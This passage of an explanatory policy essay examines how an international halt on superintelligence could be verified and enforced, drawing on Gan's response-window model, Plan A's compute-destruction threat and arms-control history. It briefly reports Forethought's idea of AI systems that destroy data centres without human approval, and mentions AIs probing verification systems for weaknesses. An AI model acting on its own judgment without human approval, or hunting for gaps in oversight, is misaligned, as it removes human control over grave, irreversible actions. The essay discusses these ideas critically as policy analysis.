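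According to a reply in the same discussion, exchanging officials could spread the algorithms the agreement is meant to prohibit. If inspectors in a laboratory saw a highly efficient algorithm, both governments would know it and could run it in secret. Inspectors can check a data centre without learning how to build one, but anyone qualified to recognise a prohibited discovery is probably qualified to use it. The agreement would then survive only if each government feared the algorithm enough not to run it, even if it suspected the other of doing so. A defender of Plan A adds that restricting researchers' speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

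Automation might make research visible again, because human researchers need little more than offices, while thousands of AI agents doing their work would need a lot of chips. A verifier could look for those agents in the records of declared data centres. But the agents might run on a legal model, so an audit that only separated training from other uses would miss them. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping models inside secure data centres and closely monitoring how people use them. They also suggest designing AI systems to refuse work that violates an international agreement. They think developers could probably do this for 2024 systems after a few years of work, but might find it extremely difficult with more capable ones.

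### Evidence that both sides can dispute

Plan A estimates how much China could divert without leaving unambiguous evidence. American officials might still have plenty of ambiguous evidence. A count might come up 300 chips short, a network tap might stop recording for six hours, or an engineer might report a rumour about a building she had never entered. Each could be a sign of cheating or an ordinary mistake. If equipment failed at 1% of a thousand monitored sites each month, inspectors would have ten incidents a month to explain even if nobody cheated. Frequent false alarms would help a cheat, because one more alarm would attract little attention.

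Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a shared fear of AI would not settle who keeps the technological lead or who may inspect military-linked facilities. He thinks Plan A tries to attract China with access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. His objection would still apply if every monitoring device worked perfectly, because governments would first have to agree where to install them.

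The same disagreements would affect how officials interpreted the evidence. An American official who already thought China was using the halt to catch up would take the missing six hours more seriously than one who thought China also feared superintelligence. Negotiators could reduce such disputes by agreeing in advance how long a monitor may be out of service, who repairs it, and when inspectors may visit without notice. But a president would still have to judge whether a particular failure was deliberate, and if 15,000 chips were missing, waiting three weeks for better evidence could give a secret project time to finish its run.

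## Responding to a violation in time

Finding a secret project helps only if someone can still respond. One prohibited training run might take three weeks, but a state that wants to overtake a paused rival needs many runs and a lot of research between them. The response window is the time from the start of a breakout until a response would come too late. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models how this window changes during a pause, how much monitoring two governments would need, and how much they would be willing to pay for.

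### A window that shrinks

Gan's scenario begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, with the follower six months behind the leader. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, and copying accounts for 81% of its progress at first. As the gap closes, the follower has less to copy and slows down, so it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

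During a halt neither side's models improve, but companies keep building data centres to serve their customers. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. A follower that breaks out after a year can therefore do research twice as fast as when the halt began, and catches up in 8.61 months. After two years it catches up in 5.74 months. A foreign observer would not detect this change by comparing the two countries' best models.

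Inspectors who take ten months to find a breakout would find it in time at the start of the pause but too late a year into it. A long agreement would therefore need to require faster detection each year.

### Monitoring that deters, and monitoring that governments would buy

Suppose that once somebody starts cheating, inspectors produce m findings a month on average. Over a window of w months, their chance of catching the breakout in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan then uses the payoffs from his race game, where C is the value of a mutual pause, T of advancing without a response, and R of an open race. A cheat that escapes gets T. One that inspectors catch in time gets R, because the other side restarts its own programme. A state therefore keeps to the pause if

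C ≥ (1 − e^(−mw))R + e^(−mw)T.

Rearranging this gives the least monitoring that deters cheating:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

ξ (xi) measures temptation. It is zero when a successful breakout pays no better than the pause, and it rises as a breakout becomes more attractive. If the window halves, the required monitoring doubles.

Monitoring costs each state ηm, where η (eta) is the cost of one finding a month. A state will sign only if the pause, minus this cost, is worth at least as much as a race, so m can be at most (C − R)/η. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least ξη/(C − R), which Gan calls the critical window.

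In his example, C is 2.5, T is 3.2 and R is 1.0 for both states, so ξ = ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. He sets η at 27, which means neither state will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. The critical window is therefore 6.89 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls below this window 18.9 months into the pause. The last column below, which follows from his figures, gives the chance of catching a breakout in time at the highest rate of findings both states would accept.

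| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the pause after paying for them | Best affordable chance of catching a breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | 49% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | 43% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | 38% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | 33% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | 27% |

A chance of only about 32% of catching a breakout in time is enough to deter cheating, because a state loses so much if it is caught. This is much more encouraging for negotiators than for a defence ministry, since a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To catch 90% of breakouts at the start of the pause, inspectors would need about 0.19 findings a month, roughly three and a half times what either state would pay for.

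By month 24, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave each state with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it expects from an open race. On these numbers, the halt can end without anyone cheating, because both governments would rather race than continue the inspections.

### What moves the date

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
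| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has the leader's compute but is still six months behind | Never holds |
| Equal rivals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never holds |
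| The leader would get 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |

With cheaper monitoring, the model's range ends at month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause, because after that a cheat could not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

Matched safety research makes the pause safer. In Gan's example, it lowers the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. A safer pause is worth more to each state, so each is less tempted to cheat and more willing to pay for monitoring.

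The situation is worse when rivals are nearly equal, and the United States and China may be closer to equal than the rivals in Gan's main example. In that example, the follower relies so heavily on copying that its own research equals what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. According to Epoch AI's figures, China has received about 14% as much AI compute as the United States since 2022. If both countries put the same share into research, Gan's assumptions imply that China's own research would be about 37% as fast as America's. Gan gives a date of month 8.0 for a follower at 27% and month 2.5 for one at 42%, so China's date would fall between them.

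Plan A would have two opposing effects on the date. According to Forethought, compute under Plan A would grow by a factor of only about 1.3 to 2 a year in the late 2030s, compared with a factor of four in Gan's model. At the middle of that range, compute would take about 57 months to grow as much as it does in the first 18.9 months of Gan's model, which is nearly the whole of Plan A's five-year stop. But Plan A would also leave China with more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040. In Gan's model, the pause never holds against a follower with that share of the leader's compute if the follower is six months behind and has little to copy.

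Greater danger makes cooperation more valuable, but it can also make the threat to restart less believable. The payoffs above assume a 40% risk of catastrophe in an open race, but in the scenario behind the model the risk is 80%, against 2.3% if both sides complete the 36-month pause. At that level of risk, a leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching the follower cheating, and the follower would know it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. The pause can then hold only until month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a risk of only 25%, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the pause can hold for only a few days.

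### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan's paper is new, has a single author and has not been peer-reviewed. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, though the main example is simple enough to check by hand. He chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost himself and presents the results as an illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The finding that growing compute shortens the window is more robust, because it requires only that the follower's research speed up as its compute grows.

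The model covers one round of decisions. A state that starts cheating cannot stop, and the two sides cannot renegotiate or build up a record of good behaviour, though either might make a real agreement easier to keep. In the model, every inspection finding is also true and public. If inspectors instead raised a false alarm every 31 months on average, as often as they would detect a real breakout at the start of the pause, the chance of an unnecessary race in the first year would be 32%.

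In Gan's model, monitoring only uses up resources, whereas governments mostly worry that it would give away secrets. If opening its data centres reduced each state's payoff by more than about 0.64 on Gan's scale, or 43% of its gain from cooperating, the pause in his model could not hold even at the start.

He also assumes that a state has lost something decisive once its rival overtakes it. In his simulation, a leader that sits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the next milestone first, in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody left to copy. A Chinese breakout would therefore be dangerous only if China could exploit a temporary lead. The model is less informative about an American breakout, because Gan fixes China's response window at 12 months. If that window also shrank as compute grew, the date could move earlier, to month 12.4.

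### Resuming development

In Gan's model, a government responds to a violation by restarting its own development. This is the easiest response to carry out, because the government only has to lift the ban on its own companies and doesn't need to find the hidden site or cross a border. The threat to restart is believable in the main example because, once one country is caught cheating, the other gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting.

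Development would have to restart quickly. If restarting took more than about five months, the pause could not hold from the first day, because the critical window plus the delay would exceed the 12 months available. A company might restart within weeks after a short pause, but after ten years many of its researchers would have retired or changed fields. A government could keep teams and training plans ready, but its rival would struggle to distinguish this from preparation for a breakout.

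Kokotajlo offers some reassurance about small secret projects. If one with a tiny share of the world's chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the legal projects, with vastly more compute, could probably do it in a few months, so the country that had kept its promise would still win the race. But to win, it would have to build superintelligence within months, when both governments had agreed that even taking years was too dangerous.

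### Sabotage and force

A government could instead destroy the secret project and keep the halt in place. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed MAIM, which relies on this threat, for a world without an agreement. Under a halt, the attacker would have a stronger justification because the target would have broken a promise. Inspectors might also have helped locate the site.

Sabotage would be a weaker deterrent than going back to racing. As under MAIM, a cheat whose project was destroyed would lose only the money it had spent, so inspectors would have to catch 54% of breakouts in time instead of 32%. The critical window would be 13.9 months, longer than the 12 available at the start. But sabotage may have a longer window than a restart, because an attack can still work after the cheat has pulled ahead, as long as the cheat has not yet built something that can protect it.

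A president would have the same reasons as under MAIM to hesitate before attacking a nuclear power. The threat of force would be far more believable against a country without nuclear weapons, so force would probably do more to protect a halt from other countries than from the United States or China.

### Sanctions and export controls

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose starts with milder measures, including export controls on AI chips and on what chip factories need, economic sanctions, and visa bans. It reserves disrupting superintelligence projects for when that is necessary. Governments already impose these milder measures in lesser disputes, so threats to use them are credible.

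Chip controls are too slow to stop a project that already has its chips. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity from the outset lengthens its catch-up time only from 12 months to 13.3. Halving the rate at which it copies the leader lengthens that time to 14.9 months. Better security inside American laboratories might therefore preserve more time to respond than another round of chip controls would. Plan A would give up that protection because it would have companies publish their methods.

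China has its own means of pressure. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* lists rare earths, most metals and electrical transformers among the products in which China leads. Withholding them would delay new American data centres but leave existing ones running.

Sanctions could still deter cheating by making it worse to be caught, however late they take effect. If they left a cheating country worse off by a further 1.0 on Gan's scale, in addition to the harm from the race it had provoked, the critical window would fall to 4.4 months and the pause could hold until about month 31. That calculation ignores the cost to the country imposing the sanctions, which would be considerable between two large trading partners. It also assumes that leaders who expect to have superintelligence would still care about trade.

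### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A's last resort is mutually assured compute destruction. Each country could destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal, so if the deal collapsed, both would return to roughly the compute they had when they signed.

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes two ways to respond to a violation in time. Engineers could design new chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. Or each country could build its new data centres abroad, within its rival's reach, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If Chinese troops came for the site in Mongolia, its staff would probably wreck the chips rather than hand them over, and China would not have to fire missiles at data centres in Virginia. Kokotajlo would use both methods, partly because politicians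 are right to suspect that somebody could hack the codes.

The response would have to be much faster than anything in Gan's example. Forethought warns that with the compute of the 2030s, a country that cheated might finish an intelligence explosion (a burst of progress driven by AI improving itself) within days. It might also copy its models and research elsewhere just before its data centres were destroyed. It could have secretly disabled the codes and be ready to fly in troops to defend the site. Forethought suggests, among other precautions, keeping each country's armed forces away from the places that host its data centres and stopping AIs everywhere from searching for weaknesses in the verification system. To detect violations, Plan A would publish records from research data centres as the work happens. Kokotajlo contrasts this with monthly audits, which would let a company know it had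 a month before the next check.

Forethought is most worried that nobody would order the destruction of a violator's data centres. After an American breach, China would not destroy American data centres because it would lose its own in return, just as countries avoid launching nuclear weapons for fear of retaliation. A cheat with chip factories and billions of robots could also soon rebuild, so those would have to be destroyed too, and by then they would make up most of the physical economy. Nvidia has successfully lobbied Washington to remove export controls on its chips, and resistance to destroying so much of the economy would be far stronger.

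The threat would also favor the United States. Under Plan A, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%. Each would also keep a reserve in storage that the other could not destroy. The reserves would be proportional to the compute each country had before the deal, when the United States had ten times as much as China. Carrying out the threat would therefore increase China's disadvantage from about two to one to ten to one. An American president might gain from doing it, whereas a Chinese leader punishing an American breach would fall further behind.

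Kokotajlo accepts that destruction would have enormous consequences and thinks it should. If the consequences were small, countries would threaten it over tariffs. He wants the threat to be believable only against something worse, such as an attempt to seize control of the world. He expects governments to handle lesser worries with ordinary pressure, which might be as mild as withholding an invitation to the Olympics. He thinks more frightening projects are less likely to happen.

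This works best when everyone can see how frightening a project is. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can show whether somebody has launched a missile, but a dangerous advance in AI might be visible only to a panel of experts who usually disagree. The critic also notes that a country that depended less on AI than its rival could trigger the destruction to get ahead, and that Plan A's only procedure for settling disputes before that point is for the two presidents to bargain and threaten. One of the plan's defenders, replying for the AI Futures Project, says the team debated adding more structure, would welcome a better design, and thinks even this version improves on the present. That may be true for the world as a whole, but a government deciding whether to sign would be accepting a definite new threat to its economy in exchange for protection from a danger it might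 not believe in.

To make the threat of bombing data centres credible, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry it out without human approval when they detect a violation. This would remove human hesitation, but it would also give AI the power to destroy much of the economy on its own judgment.

### Dry tinder

If the threat fails, a slowdown that allows compute to grow could leave the world in more danger than before. Forethought compares it to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. It calculates that compute under Plan A would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would once have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than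 a day if it collapsed in 2040. Whoever cheated could also immediately use every algorithm that companies had published and regulators had banned.

If the present race is almost certain to kill everyone, making a failed deal more dangerous adds little to the total risk. But if the risk without a deal is 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion anyway, Plan A could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent.

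The most direct remedy is to stop adding compute. Forethought leans towards a ban on new data centres and chip factories, with AI improving slowly through better software instead. If the deal collapsed, everyone would need time to build more compute before they could race at full speed. Governments could also allow more chips later, whereas it would be very hard to get rid of data centres the economy had come to depend on.

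Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative. But algorithms are hard to recall, and he expects new methods to be more dangerous than larger versions of familiar ones. He also wants spare compute for safe methods that need more of it. If a safe method needs ten times the compute, a world that is still building chips might have enough within a year or two. Forethought concedes that software would leak to secret projects more easily than hardware, and is unsure which approach is safer overall.

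A limit on chip production is easier to justify under a strict halt of the kind MIRI wants. The limit would prevent most of the buildup of chips that a violator could use, and it wouldn't push developers towards riskier software, because MIRI's treaty would restrict research as well. It would also keep the window for responding from shrinking, since in Gan's model the window shrinks only because compute grows. But it would leave fewer chips for permitted uses, which would make the halt less attractive to begin with.

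### Countries outside the bargain

A company that wanted to escape a halt would look for a country where it could build quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive places for data centres, largely because big projects move fastest there. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would drop to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Carnegie also estimates that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, so companies should be willing to pay at least double American electricity prices to avoid the delay. A halt lasting years would give companies a much stronger reason to relocate.

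A state that never signed the treaty could take them in without breaking it, so the members could not simply enforce its terms. Scher and colleagues would offer such states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and sanction those that still refused to join. They think the United States and China together would have enough influence to bring in nearly everyone, or to suppress whatever development remained. That seems plausible if the two act together, but less so if either suspects the other of running a project through a friendly state.

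Any sheltered project would need chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the companies that make them are in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. If Taiwan and South Korea refused to supply outsiders, the project would have to rely on ageing chips, and its threat would grow slowly. If either kept selling, the project could expand while the United States and China paused. Suppliers could reasonably ask for something in return for refusing sales. Scher and colleagues expect that states with particular leverage over AI might join the council that runs their treaty, although each new member would make it harder for the council to act quickly.

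Countries that hosted data centres under Plan A would gain physical leverage, because they could threaten to seize or destroy the centres. Kokotajlo thinks Mongolia, which has almost no AI industry, might accept American data centres in return for part-ownership or being able to see what goes on inside. He regards the power to seize or destroy them as a large concession to the host, and thinks a deal could fail over who gets the power to destroy what. Canadians might also object to hosting a target, in which case he would look for another country.

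The United States and China would have less control as AI spread. In Plan A, other countries would have 45% of the world's compute by 2040. Forethought imagines that Europe has reached the frontier and put some of its data centres within American reach and the rest within Chinese reach. The United States could no longer stop a European breakout alone, because it would need China to destroy the data centres within Chinese reach. If China and Europe cheated together, the United States could not stop them.

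### Leaving openly

A party may also withdraw openly. Its rival then loses no time on detection and can use the whole window to respond. A notice period would help further, provided inspectors stayed until it ended and the rival could restart development before then. Notice would protect the United States better than China, because Chinese developers would restart behind American ones and with fewer chips, however much notice they had.

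Kokotajlo describes one way Plan A might fail that resembles an open withdrawal. Several years into the deal, a new American president favours faster AI development, and researchers have made real progress on alignment. American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments are not convinced, but think things will probably turn out well and are unwilling to wreck the world economy over a small chance of disaster. The United States goes ahead. Kokotajlo considers this better than the present race, because everyone would have had years to study the problem, but he admits the companies could be wrong.

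Gan suggests scheduling an earlier restart as one way to deal with the shrinking time to respond to a violation. If both sides resumed development on a known date while each still had time to respond to cheating, neither would need to leave the agreement first. But the date would depend on how fast compute was growing, and researchers might not have learned to control superintelligence by then.

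## When rival powers have stopped weapons programmes before

Governments have bargained over battleships, nuclear tests, missiles and biological weapons, often with good reason to expect cheating, though they have never jointly stopped work on superintelligence. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, including terms that winners imposed on losers. That makes such agreements only somewhat more common than wars between states. Very few required rivals to give up something that either side thought could decide a war.

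### Why arms control is rare

Both sides in an arms race could often save money by agreeing to stop. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find this explanation incomplete, because a state could prove its compliance by letting in as many inspectors as its rival wanted. They argue that states refuse because the inspectors would also learn other things, such as the locations of military targets. Harack and colleagues see the same trade-off between transparency and security in AI inspections.

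In their model, one state could secretly arm, and its rival rewards it for holding back. Secret arming is not worthwhile if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

k is the cost of trying to build the weapon for one period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than if caught and punished. S is the two sides' combined savings from the deal, and the most the rival can offer as a reward. δ discounts future payoffs. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

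With invented values of 3 for S, 10 for G, 10% for λ and 0.1 for k, and no discounting, the rival needs at least a 22% chance of detecting an attempt in each period. If the weapon is worth 20 instead of 10, the minimum rises to 59%. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because one hidden bomb matters less when everyone has a hundred.

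A deal must also be safe for the state being inspected. If inspections reveal so much that its rival would do better to attack or build up its own forces, that state will refuse them. No deal is possible when deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow.

However, if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, even over a decisive weapon, because a rival that saw a violation immediately would be no worse off than if it had never signed. This is encouraging for a halt, but it assumes that the rival could respond as quickly as it could have without the deal, and a country that had closed its frontier laboratories for ten years probably couldn't.

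Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. In one of these, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office responsible for his security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the inspectors could have revealed how he was guarded. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

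Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without any inspections, because a hull took years to build and spies could see it. The same powers failed to limit armies and aircraft. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to bombers, so an agreement would have needed inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war material had become. In the Cold War, the two superpowers mostly limited weapons they could watch from outside.

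The main finding is that rivals reach arms agreements when they can verify compliance from outside, or when inspections would reveal little beyond compliance. The evidence comes largely from what officials said at the time, and officials who dislike a treaty have a strong incentive to cite the risk of spying. But the theory explains why the same governments agreed to limit some weapons and not others, which general hostility between them does not explain.

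### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and offered to give them up. A committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, proposed an international authority that would own all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant, the committee concluded in its report that inspection and policing were poor means of control. International ownership would make the rule simpler, because anyone else running a uranium plant would be breaking it, whatever the plant's stated purpose.

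The committee had proposed no penalties. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June, added them and insisted that no country could use its veto to escape them, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto and to ban and destroy the bombs before setting up controls, whereas the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls worked.

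Without satellites, the only way to check Soviet mines and laboratories was to visit them. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Andrei Gromyko, Stalin's negotiator, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The Soviet Union abstained when the Baruch Plan came to a vote in December 1946, and by early 1947 the plan had failed, according to the Department of Energy. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949.

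In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) think there were more than enough causes for the failure, including mistrust, conflicting global interests and very different expectations of a deal. They also find that radical proposals can become official policy even when some supporters are lukewarm or cynical. An American or Chinese offer to halt superintelligence development would therefore be weak evidence that the government making it expected to stop. The Soviet stance also fits Gan's model, in which a pause that freezes everyone's position appeals much less to the follower than to the leader.

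### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

Rivals found it easier to stop testing bombs than to stop making them. In late 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended tests while they negotiated a treaty. They stood to lose improvements to their warheads. They had no inspectors, but aircraft can collect radioactive debris from a large atmospheric explosion thousands of kilometres away. Small underground explosions are harder to identify because they are hard to distinguish from earthquakes.

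The suspension lasted almost three years. President Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, but it did not resume then. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, with about two days' notice, and its new series included the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. A series like that takes months to prepare. The United States restarted underground tests within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to resume a full programme in the atmosphere.

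The side that prepared for the end of the pause gained nearly eight months without testing in secret. The United States could tolerate this because it had far more warheads, but its average lead in AI is less than eight months.

The two governments tried again to agree on a nuclear test ban after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Both accepted some inspections of suspicious underground tremors, but the Americans wanted about seven a year and the Soviets would allow three. They resolved the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. All three original parties have broadly kept to it.

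The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was also easy to keep because it allowed underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out hundreds of them and continued to improve their warheads. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but hardly slowed the arms race. An AI agreement that capped only the largest training runs and left research alone could have a similar result.

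### Missile defence, 1972 to 2002

In the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were both building interceptors to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. A good defence might have let one of them strike first and survive the reply, so each new system gave the other side a reason to build more missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 amendment cut the limit to one site.

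Satellites could detect the launchers and their enormous radars. Coe and Vaynman argue that the talks that produced this treaty succeeded, after similar talks on a missile freeze had failed in 1964, because satellites had improved. Neither side was sure the interceptors would work against a large attack, and many Americans objected to paying for them or living near them. In 1969 the US Senate split evenly over whether to deploy the system. The one American site closed within months of becoming fully operational.

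Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that the Nixon administration wanted the treaty to bring fewer weapons, a more stable balance and an advantage over the Soviet Union. A government can sign an arms treaty and keep competing. It may even prefer a limit because it restricts something its rival does better.

The Soviet Union violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. American satellites found it in 1983. The Soviet government denied the violation until 1989, then agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout the dispute.

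In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had lasted 30 years. He wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. Most of the conditions that had made the treaty attractive to Washington were also gone, since the Soviet Union no longer existed, Russia was much weaker, and interceptors had improved.

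### Biological weapons, 1972

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. His government had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones, which are slow, unpredictable and cheap enough for poorer countries to copy. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, but it has no inspections. A laboratory that makes vaccines can also grow weapons, and a small sample is enough to restart a weapons programme.

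The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. It employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation called Biopreparat that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the Russian government acknowledged the programme only in 1992, after defectors had described it.

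The Soviet programme is the most worrying precedent for a halt on AI research. It was very large, yet it stayed mostly hidden for nearly two decades, despite a fatal accident and close surveillance by foreign spies. Even after it came to light, the American government opposed routine inspections, largely to protect its own biodefence work. A secret AI project that needed many chips would be easier to find than the Soviet programme was, but one that worked only on algorithms might not be.

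The cheating also did surprisingly little damage to the balance of power, because the United States had given up a weapon it could do without. The damage would be greater if a rival secretly built superintelligence.

### Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 to 2019

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In Europe, some of these could reach their targets in about ten minutes, which left leaders almost no time to judge whether a warning was real. But both countries could still hit the same targets with longer-range missiles or with missiles launched from submarines and aircraft.

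The banned missiles sat on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily lose track of. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere, at any time. Coe and Vaynman report that the Soviets refused, and that American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to stealth technology and other secrets.

The final design was much narrower. Inspectors could continuously watch a single missile factory, using a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also come to think that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991.

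Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as planned. American officials later dated the first tests of a prohibited Russian missile to the late 2000s. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, which Russia denied. It withdrew from the treaty in 2019, also pointing out that China was free to build such missiles.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The roughly ten years between the first Russian tests and the American withdrawal support this. The Krasnoyarsk radar is weaker evidence, since Washington complained loudly and Moscow gave way, though it took six years. In Gan's main example, the whole response window is 12 months at the start of a pause.

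### What the lasting agreements had in common

| Agreement | Could a rival check? | Doubts about military value | Rough parity | Recent crisis | Pressure at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Only from inside the country | None | No | World war just over | Little | Never began |
| Test moratorium | Large tests | Some | No | No | Fear of fallout | Nearly three years |
| Partial Test Ban | Yes | Some | No | Cuba | Fear of fallout | Still in force |
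| ABM Treaty | Yes, by satellite | Strong | Yes | No | Cost and location | 30 years |
| Biological weapons | No | Strong in Washington only | Unclear | No | Some | Soviet Union cheated |
| INF Treaty | Yes, with inspectors | Some | Yes | War scares of the early 1980s | European protests | 31 years |

The explanation that best fits these cases is that rivals kept agreements for decades when they could monitor compliance, or at least detect violations. The INF Treaty worked while inspectors were present, and the dispute that ended it was over missiles tested after they had left. But monitoring did not stop countries from leaving openly, as the Soviet Union left the nuclear testing moratorium in 1961 and the United States announced its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2001.

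Doubts about a weapon's military value help stop a programme only if both sides share them. The United States saw little military value in biological weapons, but the Soviet Union plainly disagreed. Opinions can also change, as American opinion on missile defence did. A halt that depended on both governments thinking superintelligence useless or uncontrollable could fail if one promising safety result changed either government's mind.

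Parity seems less important than people often claim. It probably helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree to limit missiles, but the 1963 test ban held even though the United States was far ahead in warheads. A leader and a follower can both accept a limit if it still lets the follower catch up in other ways. The Baruch Plan would have prevented the Soviet Union from catching up.

A crisis can make rival powers more or less willing to stop a weapons programme. The Cuban Missile Crisis helped produce the test ban, but the Soviet Union had ended the earlier moratorium on nuclear testing less than three weeks after the Berlin Wall went up. The ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention were both agreed without a recent near-war. These cases therefore give only modest support to the hope that a frightening AI accident would lead to a halt.

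Public opposition to cost or danger had more influence in the United States and Western Europe than in the Soviet Union, where citizens could not vote the government out. Vaynman proposes a different domestic cause, political upheaval, which makes a country's rival less sure of its old judgments. If officials were 90% certain that an adversary would cheat, and a change of leadership reduces that to 50%, a closely monitored deal may become worth the risk. In 1987 each side had reason to wonder whether the other was changing. If Vaynman is right, a new leader in Washington or Beijing could create an opening for a deal before anyone knew whether that leader was friendlier.

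Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The United States and China could find a halt more attractive if it also kept everyone else from catching up.

### How superintelligence differs

Large data centres, like battleships, are expensive, slow to build and visible from above. But a battleship looked nothing like a cargo ship, whereas the same data centre can be used to train a prohibited model or to answer customers' questions. Coe and Vaynman make the same distinction between warships and cyber weapons. They also note that the interwar powers never tried banning all motor vehicles, civilian and military, which would have made violations easy to see but at an enormous cost to the economy. MIRI's low ceiling on training has some of the same advantage and some of the same cost.

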